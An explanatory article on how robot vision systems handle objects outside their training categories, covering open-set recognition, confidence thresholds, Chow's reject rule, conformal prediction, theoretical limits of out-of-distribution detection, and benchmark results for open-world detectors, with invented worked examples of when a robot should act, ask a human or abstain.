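# When robots meet objects they do not know: recognising the unknown, asking a human, and abstaining

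## What a robot can do when it meets an object it does not know

Object recognition software turns a robot's camera image into names for the things in front of it. Engineers usually build it by training a model on pictures labelled from a list drawn up in advance. That list can be complete on a factory line, but not in a home, a hospital or a street, where people keep bringing in things it left out. When a robot meets one of these things, it can carry on as though the object were familiar, look again, ask a person, or leave it alone. The two choices that sound safe, asking and leaving it alone, both depend on the robot noticing that the object is unfamiliar, which is much of the difficulty.

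Suppose a robot clears tables in a care home. Its developers trained it to recognise six categories: plate, cup, bowl, cutlery, bottle and napkin. It puts bottles and napkins in the bin and takes everything else to the dishwasher. A resident leaves her asthma inhaler next to her cup. The robot was never trained on inhalers, so the inhaler is an unknown object, meaning one whose category was missing from the system's training or from the list of things to look for.

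### From the image to the bin

In rough outline, a detector first finds a region of the camera image that seems to contain an object and draws a box around it. A classifier scores the contents of the box against each category, and the system discards boxes whose best score falls below a set threshold. For each remaining box, a planner looks up what to do with an object in the highest-scoring category. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues, 2018) contrasts ordinary computer vision, which turns images into information, with robotic vision, which turns images into actions. The care-home robot throws the inhaler away if it classifies it as a bottle, whereas the same error in a photo archive produces a wrong caption.

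The wrong label results from how the classifier calculates its output. Most classifiers end with a function called softmax, which converts raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, point out that the classifier must therefore divide all its probability among the known categories, even when none of them fits. Suppose softmax gives the inhaler 0.92 for bottle and 0.05 for cup, with the other four categories splitting the remainder. The 0.92 means that "bottle" scored higher than the other five categories, but it does not measure how much the inhaler resembles a bottle. Meyer and Drummond (2019), in *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision*, describe such a recogniser as failing silently, since its output does not distinguish the inhaler from a real bottle.

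Detectors tend to mistake an unknown object for a known one that it resembles. In *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024), detectors labelled a goat as a cow, a bed as a sofa, and a giraffe as a cow, sheep, dog or horse.

A detector can also miss the inhaler. It is trained to find the listed objects and ignore the rest of the scene. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) explains that an unknown object may therefore get a wrong name or no bounding box. If the inhaler gets no box, the robot won't put it in the bin, but it may still put a plate down on it.

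Newer designs change the details of this process. An open-vocabulary detector finds objects that match any words a user supplies, so its list is easy to extend, but it gives an inhaler that isn't on the list either one of the supplied names or no name. A vision-language-action model goes straight from images and an instruction to movements, so the robot may put the inhaler somewhere without the model ever producing a label that a person could check.

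### Closed-set, open-set and open-world recognition

The care-home robot does closed-set recognition, so it must give every object it boxes one of six names. Open-set recognition allows one more answer, "none of the categories I know". Open-world recognition also learns the new category once someone or something supplies a label. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defines it as having three parts: a recogniser that can return "unknown", a process that labels the collected unknowns, and a learning step that adds the new categories to the recogniser. Bendale and Boult would like to automate all three, but they assume that people do the labelling. An open-set robot would mark an inhaler as unknown, while an open-world robot would also get the word "inhaler" from a nurse and, after enough examples, recognise the next one.

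Robot planning researchers use "open world" differently. *Open-World Reasoning for Service Robots* (Jiang, Walker and colleagues, 2019) calls the world open because a user may mention an object that the robot has not yet seen. The robot knows what a water bottle is but has not seen the particular bottle the user mentions. It adds a hypothetical bottle to its knowledge base, plans as if the bottle existed, goes to look, and replans around the real one if it finds it. The method requires the robot to already have the concept of the object, so it would fail at the first step with the inhaler.

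### Unknown, badly seen, or badly specified

A robot can have trouble with objects on a table for several reasons, which need different remedies. An inhaler may belong to a category the robot does not know. A cup half under a napkin belongs to a known category but is hard to see. If someone says "Put the cup away" when there are three cups on the table, the robot may recognise all three perfectly and still be unable to tell which one the speaker meant. Moving the camera will probably let the robot identify the half-covered cup. It will not show which of the three cups the speaker meant, and it will only give a sharper picture of the inhaler, which the robot still cannot name.

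In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) complain that their field uses these terms interchangeably, and they propose fixed meanings. Uncertainty is incomplete knowledge, as when a robot is told to fetch a toy car from under a table but cannot see there, and so should move to get a better view. Ambiguity is an expression with two or more distinct readings, such as "the apple" where several apples lie. Vagueness is a concept without sharp boundaries, as in "clean this table thoroughly". The scheme sorts instructions well but is less help with the inhaler. It classes both the inhaler and the half-covered cup as missing knowledge, and a robot needs to tell these two cases apart to decide whether another look is worth the time.

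The problems also combine. An inhaler under a napkin, with a resident saying "bring me that", has all of them at once.

### An unknown object need not look uncertain

A robot could try to catch the inhaler by rejecting any input it is not confident about, a method that has helped somewhat but has not solved the problem. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) describes the hope behind it, which is that an unknown input would get a low probability for every category and a threshold would then reject it.

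Boult and colleagues (2019) write in *Learning and the Unknown* that "uncertain is not unknown", because unknown inputs need not appear uncertain to the system. Images can be thought of as points on a map, with similar images close together and borders between categories that are set by training. Confidence is low near a border, where a squat bottle might pass for a cup. An inhaler can land far from every bottle in the training set but deep inside the bottle region, where confidence is high. Bendale and Boult call the regions far from all training examples open space, and they warn that rejecting only the cases near a border does not address inputs that fall there.

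A classifier can also judge an inhaler to be very similar to the bottles it knows. Chen and colleagues tested how well a classifier handles such similarity, using photographs of birds from 100 species it knew and 100 it did not. With a plain confidence threshold, it accepted 16.3% of the unfamiliar birds as familiar. Among the unfamiliar birds to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.9, it accepted 44.2%, even though the threshold was strict enough to reject about 24% of the birds it knew. Part of the gap between 16.3% and 44.2% arises because the second figure covers only confident cases, but those are the cases in which a robot would act without asking anyone. A stronger image model did not solve the problem. On photographs of aircraft, a newer model raised the share of known types that the system named correctly and accepted from 10.1% to 49.5%, but the share of confident unknowns that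 it accepted also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%. These tests used image collections rather than robots, and the chosen categories were closely related. Objects on a table may be easier to tell apart, or an inhaler may happen to look a lot like a small bottle.

Boult and colleagues also judge it insufficient to add a background category, a seventh label for "anything else". The robot has to learn this label from examples that someone has thought to include.

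### The possible responses

The robot does not always need to identify an object before acting on it. To move the inhaler to one side, it needs the object's position, outline and rough size, which it can estimate even for objects outside its known categories. Sünderhauf and colleagues add that a robot which grasps by inferred shape should allow for errors in that shape when it plans where to grip. Acting on shape and position is fast and interrupts nobody, but shape does not show what matters most about some objects. An inhaler's outline does not show that it is medicine, or that squeezing the canister releases a dose.

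A robot can look again in several ways. *ActiveArena* (2026), a benchmark for robots that control their own viewpoint, distinguishes "search", in which the robot turns its head or torso to examine other parts of the workspace, from "focus", in which it gets a clearer view of a detail such as the size label on a T-shirt. For the inhaler, focus could mean turning it until the pharmacy sticker faces the camera. A robot can also use touch to learn what it cannot see. In *When to Make a Decision*, da Silva Barros, Kerzel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that lifts boxes to find the empty ones. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) offers some experimental support for changing viewpoint, reporting that active viewpoints made checks of the scene more reliable than those of a comparison system without them. These extra checks take time, handling objects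 carries some risk of damage, and after a few views another may add nothing.

A robot defers when it hands the decision to a human, who may be in the room or at a screen elsewhere. A nurse, for example, can name the object and also explain what to do with it, which the robot could not have worked out from any number of pictures. Deferring takes up somebody's attention and makes the robot wait, and the answer may be wrong. Meyer and Drummond therefore assume that the robot can ask only a limited number of questions. Their method asks first about objects that are unlike anything labelled but similar to many other unlabelled ones, on the grounds that a cluster of strange objects probably belongs to a common category missing from the training data.

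A robot abstains when it withholds an action because it lacks sufficient grounds for it. The inhaler stays where it is, with the drawback that the table is not cleared. A useful robot also reports what it left undone, as Jiang and colleagues' robot does when its search finds nothing.

Abstaining is harder once the robot is already moving. Engineers of automated vehicles use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. Stopping alone is not enough, because a car that halts in a fast lane is still in danger, and so is a glass of water in a gripper that froze beyond the table's edge. To reach an equivalent state, the table robot would set down whatever it holds, draw back its arm and wait.

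A robot can combine these responses, for instance by looking twice and then asking. In the design by da Silva Barros and colleagues, the robot reconsiders its options after each observation. It compares taking a new viewpoint, handling the object to inspect it, asking a question and carrying out the task by how much uncertainty each would remove and how much effort and risk each would involve. Low detector confidence may lead it to inspect the object, and several similar candidates may lead it to ask a question. If confidence is above a threshold, it proceeds with the task. The designers have not yet built or tested this system. It also has the weakness described above, at least where it relies on the detector's confidence, because the robot could put an inhaler in the bin without further checks if the detector scores it 0.92 as a bottle.

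### How to measure the result

Researchers score these systems in several ways, and the same robot can look good on one measure and bad on another.

- Missed unknowns: the share of unknown objects that the system treats as familiar or fails to notice.
- False alarms: the share of known objects that it rejects as unknown.
- Coverage: the share of cases that it decides by itself.
- Selective risk: its error rate on the cases that it decides by itself.
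- Help rate: the share of tasks or steps in which it asks a human.
- Task success: the share of tasks that end as the user wanted, with or without help.

Coverage and selective risk come from work on classifiers that may decline to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the trade-off between them, in which a system can usually lower its error rate by answering fewer cases. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) lists another mistake, misidentification, in which the system correctly accepts a known object but gives it the name of a different known object.

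The following counts are invented. Each robot meets 100 objects, 90 known and 10 unknown. Without help, each would mislabel 10 of the known objects and all 10 unknown ones. Each robot asks a person about every object it rejects, and the person always answers correctly.

| Robot | Objects it asks about | Coverage | Selective risk | Missed unknowns | False alarms | Help rate | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
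| A | None | 100% | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0% | 80% |
| B | 20 known, including the 10 it would mislabel | 80% | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 10 of 10 | 20 of 90 | 20% | 90% |
| C | 10 unknown, and 10 known that it would label correctly | 80% | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 20% | 90% |
| D | All 100 | 0% | Undefined | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100% | 100% |

Robots B and C have the same coverage, selective risk, help rate and task success. B asks when it is uncertain and bins every inhaler, while C asks when an object is unknown and sends some cups to the wrong place. Selective risk does not distinguish them here because it counts every error equally. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats the error rate as a special case of a more general risk, in which some errors can weigh more than others. If a lost inhaler counted fifty times as much as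 a misplaced cup, B's risk would be fifty times C's.

B and C differ in how many unknown objects they miss, but D does as well as C on that measure. D also has the best task success, but it asks a hundred questions to achieve it. Assuming that the person never makes a mistake favours D more than the others. False alarms also need careful interpretation, because half of B's were questions about objects that it would otherwise have mislabelled.

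The table also leaves out any object that the detector never boxed. AUROC and FPR95, two statistics common in this field, measure how well a score separates correct detections from incorrect ones, so they exclude overlooked objects. Montoya and colleagues found that in one widely used test, as many as 59% of the images in a set had produced no detections. They therefore add two measures based on the objects present: unknown recall, the share of unknown objects that the system detects as unknown, and normalised open-set error, the share to which it gives a known label. If a detector flags five of ten unknown inhalers as unknown, labels two others as bottles and misses the remaining three, its unknown recall is 50% and its open-set error is 20%.

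## The theory of when to act, ask or stop

If a robot is 90% sure what an object is, whether it should act depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much time and effort asking would take. Decision theory uses these to set a confidence threshold for acting. The calculation is short, but it requires the probability that the robot is right, and the robot's own confidence is a poor estimate of that probability when the object is unknown.

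### Chow's rule

Suppose a classifier can either name an object or decline to. A correct name incurs no loss, a wrong name incurs a loss of 1, and declining incurs a loss of c, between 0 and 1. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets the problem out in this form and lets c differ from one input to the next. If p is the probability that the top label is right, naming the object has an expected loss of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore name the object when 1 − p is less than c, or equivalently when p is greater than 1 − c, and decline otherwise. This is Chow's rule, from 1970. No other rule has a lower expected loss, because this one chooses the option with the lower expected loss for every input.

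The robot does not need to know p exactly, but it does need to know which side of the threshold p is on. With c at 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The version of the rule in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows the problem more clearly, because the decision to decline depends on how far the classifier's estimated probabilities lie from the true ones, and a robot has only the estimates.

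### Adding a third option

The care-home robot can act, ask or stop. Suppose that a wrong action costs 100, a question costs 4 and leaving the object alone costs 12, in whatever units the home prefers. The person who answers is sometimes wrong, and the robot then carries out a wrong action at the usual cost of 100. If the person errs in a share h of cases, the expected costs are:

- Act: 100 × (1 − p)
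- Ask: 4 + 100 × h
- Stop: 12

Only the first line contains the robot's confidence, so the developers can work out in advance whether asking or stopping is the better alternative to acting. The robot then needs one confidence threshold.

| Human error | Cost of asking | Cost of stopping | Better alternative | Robot acts above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 12 | Ask | 96% |
| 5% | 9 | 12 | Ask | 91% |
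| 8% | 12 | 12 | Either | 88% |
| 10% | 14 | 12 | Stop | 88% |

If the person errs 5% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 9. Acting has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p), so the robot acts when its confidence p is above 91% and otherwise asks. If the person errs 10% of the time, the expected loss of asking rises to 14. Leaving the object where it is has a loss of only 12, so the robot never asks. It acts above 88% confidence and otherwise leaves the object. A less reliable helper therefore lowers the confidence the robot needs to act, but not below 88%, where acting and stopping have the same expected loss.

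The calculation uses the same h for every object. If people also find the strange objects harder, the average error rate overstates the benefit of asking in the cases where the robot most needs an answer.

### The risk-coverage curve

A developer who cannot quantify the harm of mistakes can still compare confidence thresholds on a set of labelled test objects. The robot sorts the objects by confidence, and the developer plots selective risk (the error rate on objects the robot acts on without asking) against coverage (the share of objects it acts on). If confidence is a useful guide to errors, the curve rises as coverage grows. A flat curve means the robot would do as well by choosing at random which objects to ask about.

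The lowest point on the curve is seldom the best choice, and the average can be low even when results at the margin are bad. In this invented example, the robot meets 100 objects and each question carries a penalty of 9, as above.

| Objects the robot decides itself | Errors | Selective risk | Cost of errors | Cost of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most confident | 1 | 2% | 100 | 450 | 550 |
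| 80 most confident | 6 | 7.5% | 600 | 180 | 780 |
| All 100 | 18 | 18% | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |

When the robot goes from 50 objects to 80, it makes five errors on the 30 it adds. That error rate, about 17%, is above the 9% at which asking becomes worthwhile, so the robot should have asked about those 30. The selective risk of 7.5% looks acceptable only because it is an average over all 80 objects.

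Chow's rule ties the error rate to the rejection rate. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts Chow's result that the expected cost equals the area under the curve of rejection rate against threshold, from zero to the threshold in use. This holds because each object adds either 1 − p or c to the cost, whichever is smaller. Subtracting the cost of the rejections leaves the error rate. In principle, an engineer could therefore estimate a robot's error rate in a new home without labelling anything, by counting how often it would decline at each threshold. The estimate is only as accurate as the robot's confidences. If the robot calls every inhaler a bottle with 0.97 confidence, the estimate counts 0.03 errors per inhaler when the true number is one.

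### When another look is worth its cost

Looking again makes sense if it is likely enough to change what the robot does. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that a half-covered object is a cup. Acting has an expected loss of 20 and asking has a loss of 9, so without another look it asks. Suppose also that moving the camera has a 60% chance of raising its confidence to 98% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 53%. (The weighted average is 80%, as it must be if the robot's present confidence is right.) At 98% the robot acts, with an expected loss of 2. At 53% it asks, with a loss of 9. The average loss is 4.8, which is 4.2 less than asking straight away, so looking again is worthwhile if the look itself adds a loss of less than 4.2.

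If the new view could only move the confidence to 75% or 85%, the robot would ask in either case, so looking again would have no benefit. When the robot is already 97% confident, acting has an expected loss of 3, so looking again could reduce the loss by at most 3.

The calculation works for the half-covered cup but fails for the inhaler. A sharper picture may raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, "bottle", from 0.80 to 0.98, and the robot would count that as a successful look. Two views from nearby positions also tend to share the same mistake, so they should not count as independent evidence.

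### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction drops the assumption that confidence is a true probability. It uses labelled examples to find out how low the classifier's confidence in the correct answer tends to fall, and then keeps every answer that is still plausible by that standard. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, apply it to robots that plan with a language model, and a kitchen robot that recognises mugs and bowls can use the same procedure:

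1. The developers collect and label 19 objects from the kind of place where the robot will work, none of them used in training.
2. They give each object a score, which is 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the correct label. A mug that the classifier rates 0.80 for "mug" scores 0.20.
3. They choose an error target, here 10%, and sort the scores. With N scores and a target of ε, they take the score at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. That is 20 × 0.9, so they take the 18th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
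4. For each new object, the robot keeps every label with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.70, or 0.30. If one label remains it acts, and otherwise it asks.

When the classifier rates an object 0.55 for "mug" and 0.34 for "bowl", the robot keeps both labels and asks which is right.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new object comes from the same source as the 19 calibration objects, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among the 20 scores, counting from the smallest. In the lowest 18 places, it is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score, so the robot keeps the correct label. The kept labels therefore include the correct one at least 90% of the time, even if the classifier's confidences are badly wrong. Bad confidences lead to longer lists and more questions, and Ren and colleagues note that the lists are as short as possible on average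 only if the confidences match the true probabilities.

The 90% is an average over all objects, including those the robot asks about, so the robot can be wrong more often than 10% of the time when it decides by itself. If it decides 60 objects in 100 by itself, and all ten misses fall among them, it is wrong on one in six of those decisions. The procedure also does not account for costs. If "mug" scores 0.75 and every other label scores less than 0.30, the robot acts. Under the costs used earlier, it should ask instead if 0.75 is a true probability.

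The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and with only 19 objects, about one set in twelve would leave the robot with a true rate below 80%. Ren and colleagues therefore collect 400 examples and tighten the working target, so that the chosen rate holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. In tasks with several steps, a robot's action at one step changes what it sees at the next, so the steps are not independent draws. For these tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences and score each sequence by the lowest confidence that the planner gave to a correct step.

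This becomes a guarantee about completed tasks only if we also assume that the person always picks the correct answer when the robot offers it. If the person errs 5% of the time, a 10% failure limit could become 15%.

#### The unknown object again

Suppose the kitchen robot meets an unknown object, a small candle holder that the classifier rates 0.97 for "mug". Every other label falls below 0.30, so only "mug" remains and the robot acts without asking. The robot followed the procedure correctly, but the guarantee does not apply. The calibration data contained no such object, and the counting argument holds only if the new object comes from the same source as the calibration objects.

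Adding unknown objects to the calibration set is of limited help. The correct answer for a candle holder is not on the list, so the model gives it zero confidence and its score is 1. If such objects make up 5% of what the robot meets, it can get every one of them wrong and still reach its 90% target, because the target allows 10% misses. If they make up well over 10%, the score at the chosen position will usually be 1, and the robot keeps every label and asks about everything. Ren and colleagues give their planner an extra answer, "an option not listed here". This can help with unknown objects if the model gives that answer enough confidence, but for the candle holder the confidence would have been at most 0.03.

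### What a detector can learn from known objects alone

A separate detector could flag the candle holder as unknown before the classifier names it. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, where "out-of-distribution" describes inputs that come from somewhere other than the training data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any learning method could be sure to succeed at this when it trains only on known objects. A successful method must get ever closer to the best available detector as it sees more training examples, whichever unknown objects appear later.

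Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their earlier work, that no method for detecting unknown inputs succeeds in general when those inputs can overlap with known ones. Seen from behind, an unknown inhaler and a known small bottle might produce the same image. The best policy for that image depends on how often it shows an inhaler, and the robot cannot learn that from training on bottles.

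Keeping the two kinds of input apart does not fully solve the problem. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for inputs that never overlap. It applies when three conditions hold:

- For every input, the family of detectors contains at least one that would flag it as unknown.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways it can divide up a set of inputs.
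- There is no upper limit on the number of different inputs that a detector in the family can accept as known.

Ordinary neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension, which normally means that learning will work in standard classification, but this is not enough for detecting unknowns. For fully connected networks, when known and unknown inputs never overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of images a digital camera can produce is finite, but far too large for this result to help a robot.

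The results are more encouraging for narrower problems. If developers consider only a limited number of training distributions, as when they work from a few fixed datasets, and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each set of known objects, a single detector must be close to the best both at accepting those objects and at flagging every kind of unknown object that might appear. Fang and colleagues conclude that images with clearly different subjects and styles can meet such conditions, and that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

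In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition of success so that the method can keep taking examples until it has enough, instead of fixing the number in advance. They prove that even then, a lack of overlap between known and unknown objects does not guarantee that detection is learnable, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Detection is learnable if every unknown object lies more than some distance τ from every known one, because the detector can then accept whatever is within τ of a training example and flag the rest. If the known objects also occupy a region of limited size, the number of examples can be fixed in advance. Detection is also learnable without a minimum distance if there is a limit on how abruptly the density of known or unknown inputs can change.

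For a robot, the distance is between numerical descriptions of images, and there is no guarantee that every object a visitor brings will be far enough from the known ones. An inhaler may be far from a bottle in one image model and close to it in another. It would be rash to assume a gap between closely related categories, such as the bird species in Chen and colleagues' tests. These theorems concern the worst case, though, and Garov and Chaudhuri themselves suggest that detectors may do reasonably well in practice because real data are less difficult.

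### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

The penalties so far were finite, so a robot could make up for a mistake by doing well later. Most learning algorithms are unsuited to mistakes that cannot be made up for, because they learn by trying everything. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor instead. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do and the agent does it. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through the whole period safely. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

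The goal is for the agent's chance of staying safe to approach the mentor's, and for the share of steps on which it asks to approach zero, as the number of steps T grows. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be perfect. They also assume what they call local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor approves in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's answer from one situation in another reduces safety by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

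Plaut and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions alone, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who is always safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. An agent that asks too rarely gets no answer for most sections and has to guess. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, and these risks accumulate.

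The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a family that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. The agent keeps a weighted collection of candidate policies and picks one to propose an action. If the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks occasionally at random to correct the weights. Under these conditions the agent meets both parts of the goal, because the candidate policies keep the number of mistakes low and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake from being too dangerous.

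A follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends the result to agents that must also do their job well, in a world where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the scene. This is closer to a robot's situation. A robot that smashes a vase must carry on without it, and the analysis compares the robot with a mentor who would still have the vase.

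"Approaches zero" can hide a great many questions. In the 2024 result, the bound on their number grows as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The 2025 result lowers the exponent to (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For a million decisions, and leaving out all other factors, the two formulas give:

| Dimensions | Questions, 2024 bound | Questions, 2025 bound |
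|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 (10%) | 32,000 (3%) |
| 10 | 720,000 (72%) | 534,000 (53%) |
| 100 | 966,000 (97%) | 934,000 (93%) |

These are upper bounds, so a robot might ask much less often. But a camera image usually takes many more than ten numbers to describe, and with that many dimensions the theorems do not rule out a robot that asks almost every time. The bound on the extra risk shrinks just as slowly. In the 2024 result, with ten dimensions and a million decisions, the factor that should shrink to zero is still about one half, and other terms multiply it.

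Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The agent starts with no data, and they note that examples collected beforehand could save many questions. The agent also needs to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. So it asks at the right moments only if it already has something close to such a detector, which Fang and colleagues showed cannot be learned in general. The two problems differ because the mentor theorems do not require a sharp line between known and unknown. They do require similar situations to carry similar risks, and an inhaler that looks like a bottle violates this assumption unless the robot's description of the scene separates the two.

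### Learning when there is no mentor

A robot working at night may have nobody to ask. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) give their agent two choices: abstain, which always earns zero, or follow an existing policy, which can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that the policy works in familiar situations and that similar situations have similar outcomes.

Proofs show that caution is necessary but has limits. An agent that commits on its first step whatever it sees can have an infinite expected loss if extreme situations are common enough. But if every situation is far from the familiar ones, the agent cannot safely find out whether committing would be beneficial. Abstaining throughout is then sensible, even though the agent may be giving up a reward every time.

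The algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situations and abstains everywhere outside it. It divides the region into cells and commits in each one until the results show that committing there is harmful. To learn, it accepts some bad outcomes within a limited range. For any fixed distribution of situations, its average loss per step compared with the best policy goes to zero, though again slowly when there are many dimensions.

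This agent learns nothing when it abstains, because it never sees what would have happened if it had acted. A robot that leaves every inhaler on the table will know no more about inhalers after a year, though asking a nurse once could have taught it what to do with them.

### Costs, helpers and waiting on a physical robot

The costs are the first thing a care home would struggle to supply. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* proposes limiting how often a classifier may decline to answer, so that nobody has to put a cost on an error. This controls the number of interruptions but gives the robot no reason to treat an inhaler differently from a cup. The difference matters because a higher error cost can favour stopping over asking, although the usual instinct is to involve a human when the stakes are high. If binning the object would cost 1,000 instead of 100,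 asking a person who errs 5% of the time costs 4 + 50, or 54, while stopping still costs 12. The robot should then leave the object alone unless it is more than 98.8% sure that binning it is right. Asking would be better than stopping only if the person erred less than 0.8% of the time.

These theorems don't establish how often real helpers err, so that has to be measured. Plaut and colleagues allow for an imperfect mentor, but they guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. A mentor who is safe on 99.9% of steps has about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without a catastrophe, and an agent with the same chance would meet the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it.

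In the mentor model the answer arrives before anything else happens, and in Liaw and Plaut's model abstaining is safe by definition. Both assumptions are reasonable for an inhaler on a table, provided the resident does not need it moved, but they fail for a robot holding a full glass beyond the table's edge. Suppose that freezing there carries a loss of 60, and that waiting for an answer adds 50 to the loss from asking. Asking a person who errs 5% of the time then has an expected loss of 59, and the robot should act at any confidence above 41%, even though its best guess may be more likely wrong than right. If it had asked before picking up the glass, the expected loss from asking would have been 9.

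## Tests of whether vision systems notice unfamiliar objects

To test whether a vision system notices unfamiliar objects, researchers usually leave some categories out of the training labels, run the trained system on photographs that contain those categories, and count how many of the left-out objects it flags. In ordinary photographs of homes and streets, the best recent detectors still miss more than half of them. Results from fixed tables and roads look much better, partly because developers can show the system normal scenes in advance and partly because researchers score those tests differently.

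### Thresholds on confidence and on distance

A confidence threshold fails to flag an unknown object that gets a high score, as the bird photographs showed. In a detector, it also fails when the score is low, because the threshold discards low-scoring boxes. Most of the hundreds of boxes a detector considers contain only wall or tabletop, and discarding these also discards any unknown object that scores low.

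Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, compared a standard detector's confidence on known objects, unknown objects and background. The detector had learned the 80 categories of COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. On a measure of the gap between two sets of scores, the unknown objects were 0.126 from the background and 0.405 from the known objects. A confidence threshold strict enough to remove background such as wallpaper therefore tends to remove unknown objects such as an inhaler too, so the robot can't ask a human about them.

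OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult proposed in 2015, uses distance from the known categories instead:

1. For each category, the developers average the raw scores that the classifier gives to correctly classified training images. The average for bottles has a high bottle score and some typical pattern of scores for the other five categories.
2. They measure how far each training image lies from its category's average and fit a statistical curve to the largest distances. The curve converts any later distance into a probability that the image is an outlier.
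3. When a new image arrives, OpenMax lowers the scores of the leading categories, and the further the image lies from a category's average, the more it takes away.
4. It gives the points it took away to an extra category, "unknown", and only then applies softmax.

Suppose the inhaler has a raw score of 10 for "bottle", and its distance from the average bottle gives a 70% outlier probability. OpenMax lowers the bottle score to 3 and moves the other 7 points to "unknown", which now has by far the highest score.

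The distance is only as reliable as the scores used to calculate it. The network learned to separate bottles from cups and plates, but it was not trained to separate inhalers from bottles. If the inhaler's pattern of scores resembles a typical bottle's, OpenMax does not change the label. Four years after OpenMax, *Learning and the Unknown* still judged the available open-set methods insufficient, especially for deep networks. OpenMax also takes a picture of a single object as input, so something else must first find the inhaler on the table.

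### Detectors with an "unknown" label

Open-world detectors are designed to do both jobs. The first well-known one, ORE (2021), makes use of the many things in training photographs that nobody labelled. It picks regions that its box-proposing stage rates as likely objects but that match no labelled object, and uses them as examples of "unknown". Its successors mostly changed how these regions are picked. OW-DETR (2022) picks them by how strongly they activate the network, while PROB (2023) picks no regions and instead learns from the labelled objects what objects generally look like. A detector that picks its own examples of the unknown does so using what it learned from known objects, so it can miss an object that resembles none of them, or learn that a patch of curtain is an unknown object.

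The usual test, M-OWODB, divides the COCO categories into four stages. In the first stage, the detector learns 20 categories, and the other 60 count as unknown. An unknown object counts towards unknown recall if the detector draws a box labelled "unknown" whose overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. *REAL-OW* (2026) reports an unknown recall of 4.9% for ORE, with 10,459 cases in which an unknown object received a known label. OW-DETR reached 7.5%, with 10,240 such cases, and the REAL-OW detector reached 25.5%, with 2,885. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest unknown recall, 43.5%.

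NEST also helps explain why the earlier figures were so low. Zhang, Gao and colleagues followed all 15,704 unknown objects in the first-stage test through three versions of one detector. The first version had labels only for the 20 known categories. Its boxes fitted 67.3% of the unknown objects, and it gave every one of those a known name. For instance, it labelled trucks as cars 66% of the time. The second version had an additional label, "not known", and gave it correctly to nearly all of these objects. But it found only 0.52% of the unknowns in the end, because the detector keeps the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, and empty background scored higher on "not known" (0.84 at the median) than unknown objects did (0.69). This makes sense, since an unknown object such as a zebra looks a bit like a horse, while a patch of sky resembles no known category.

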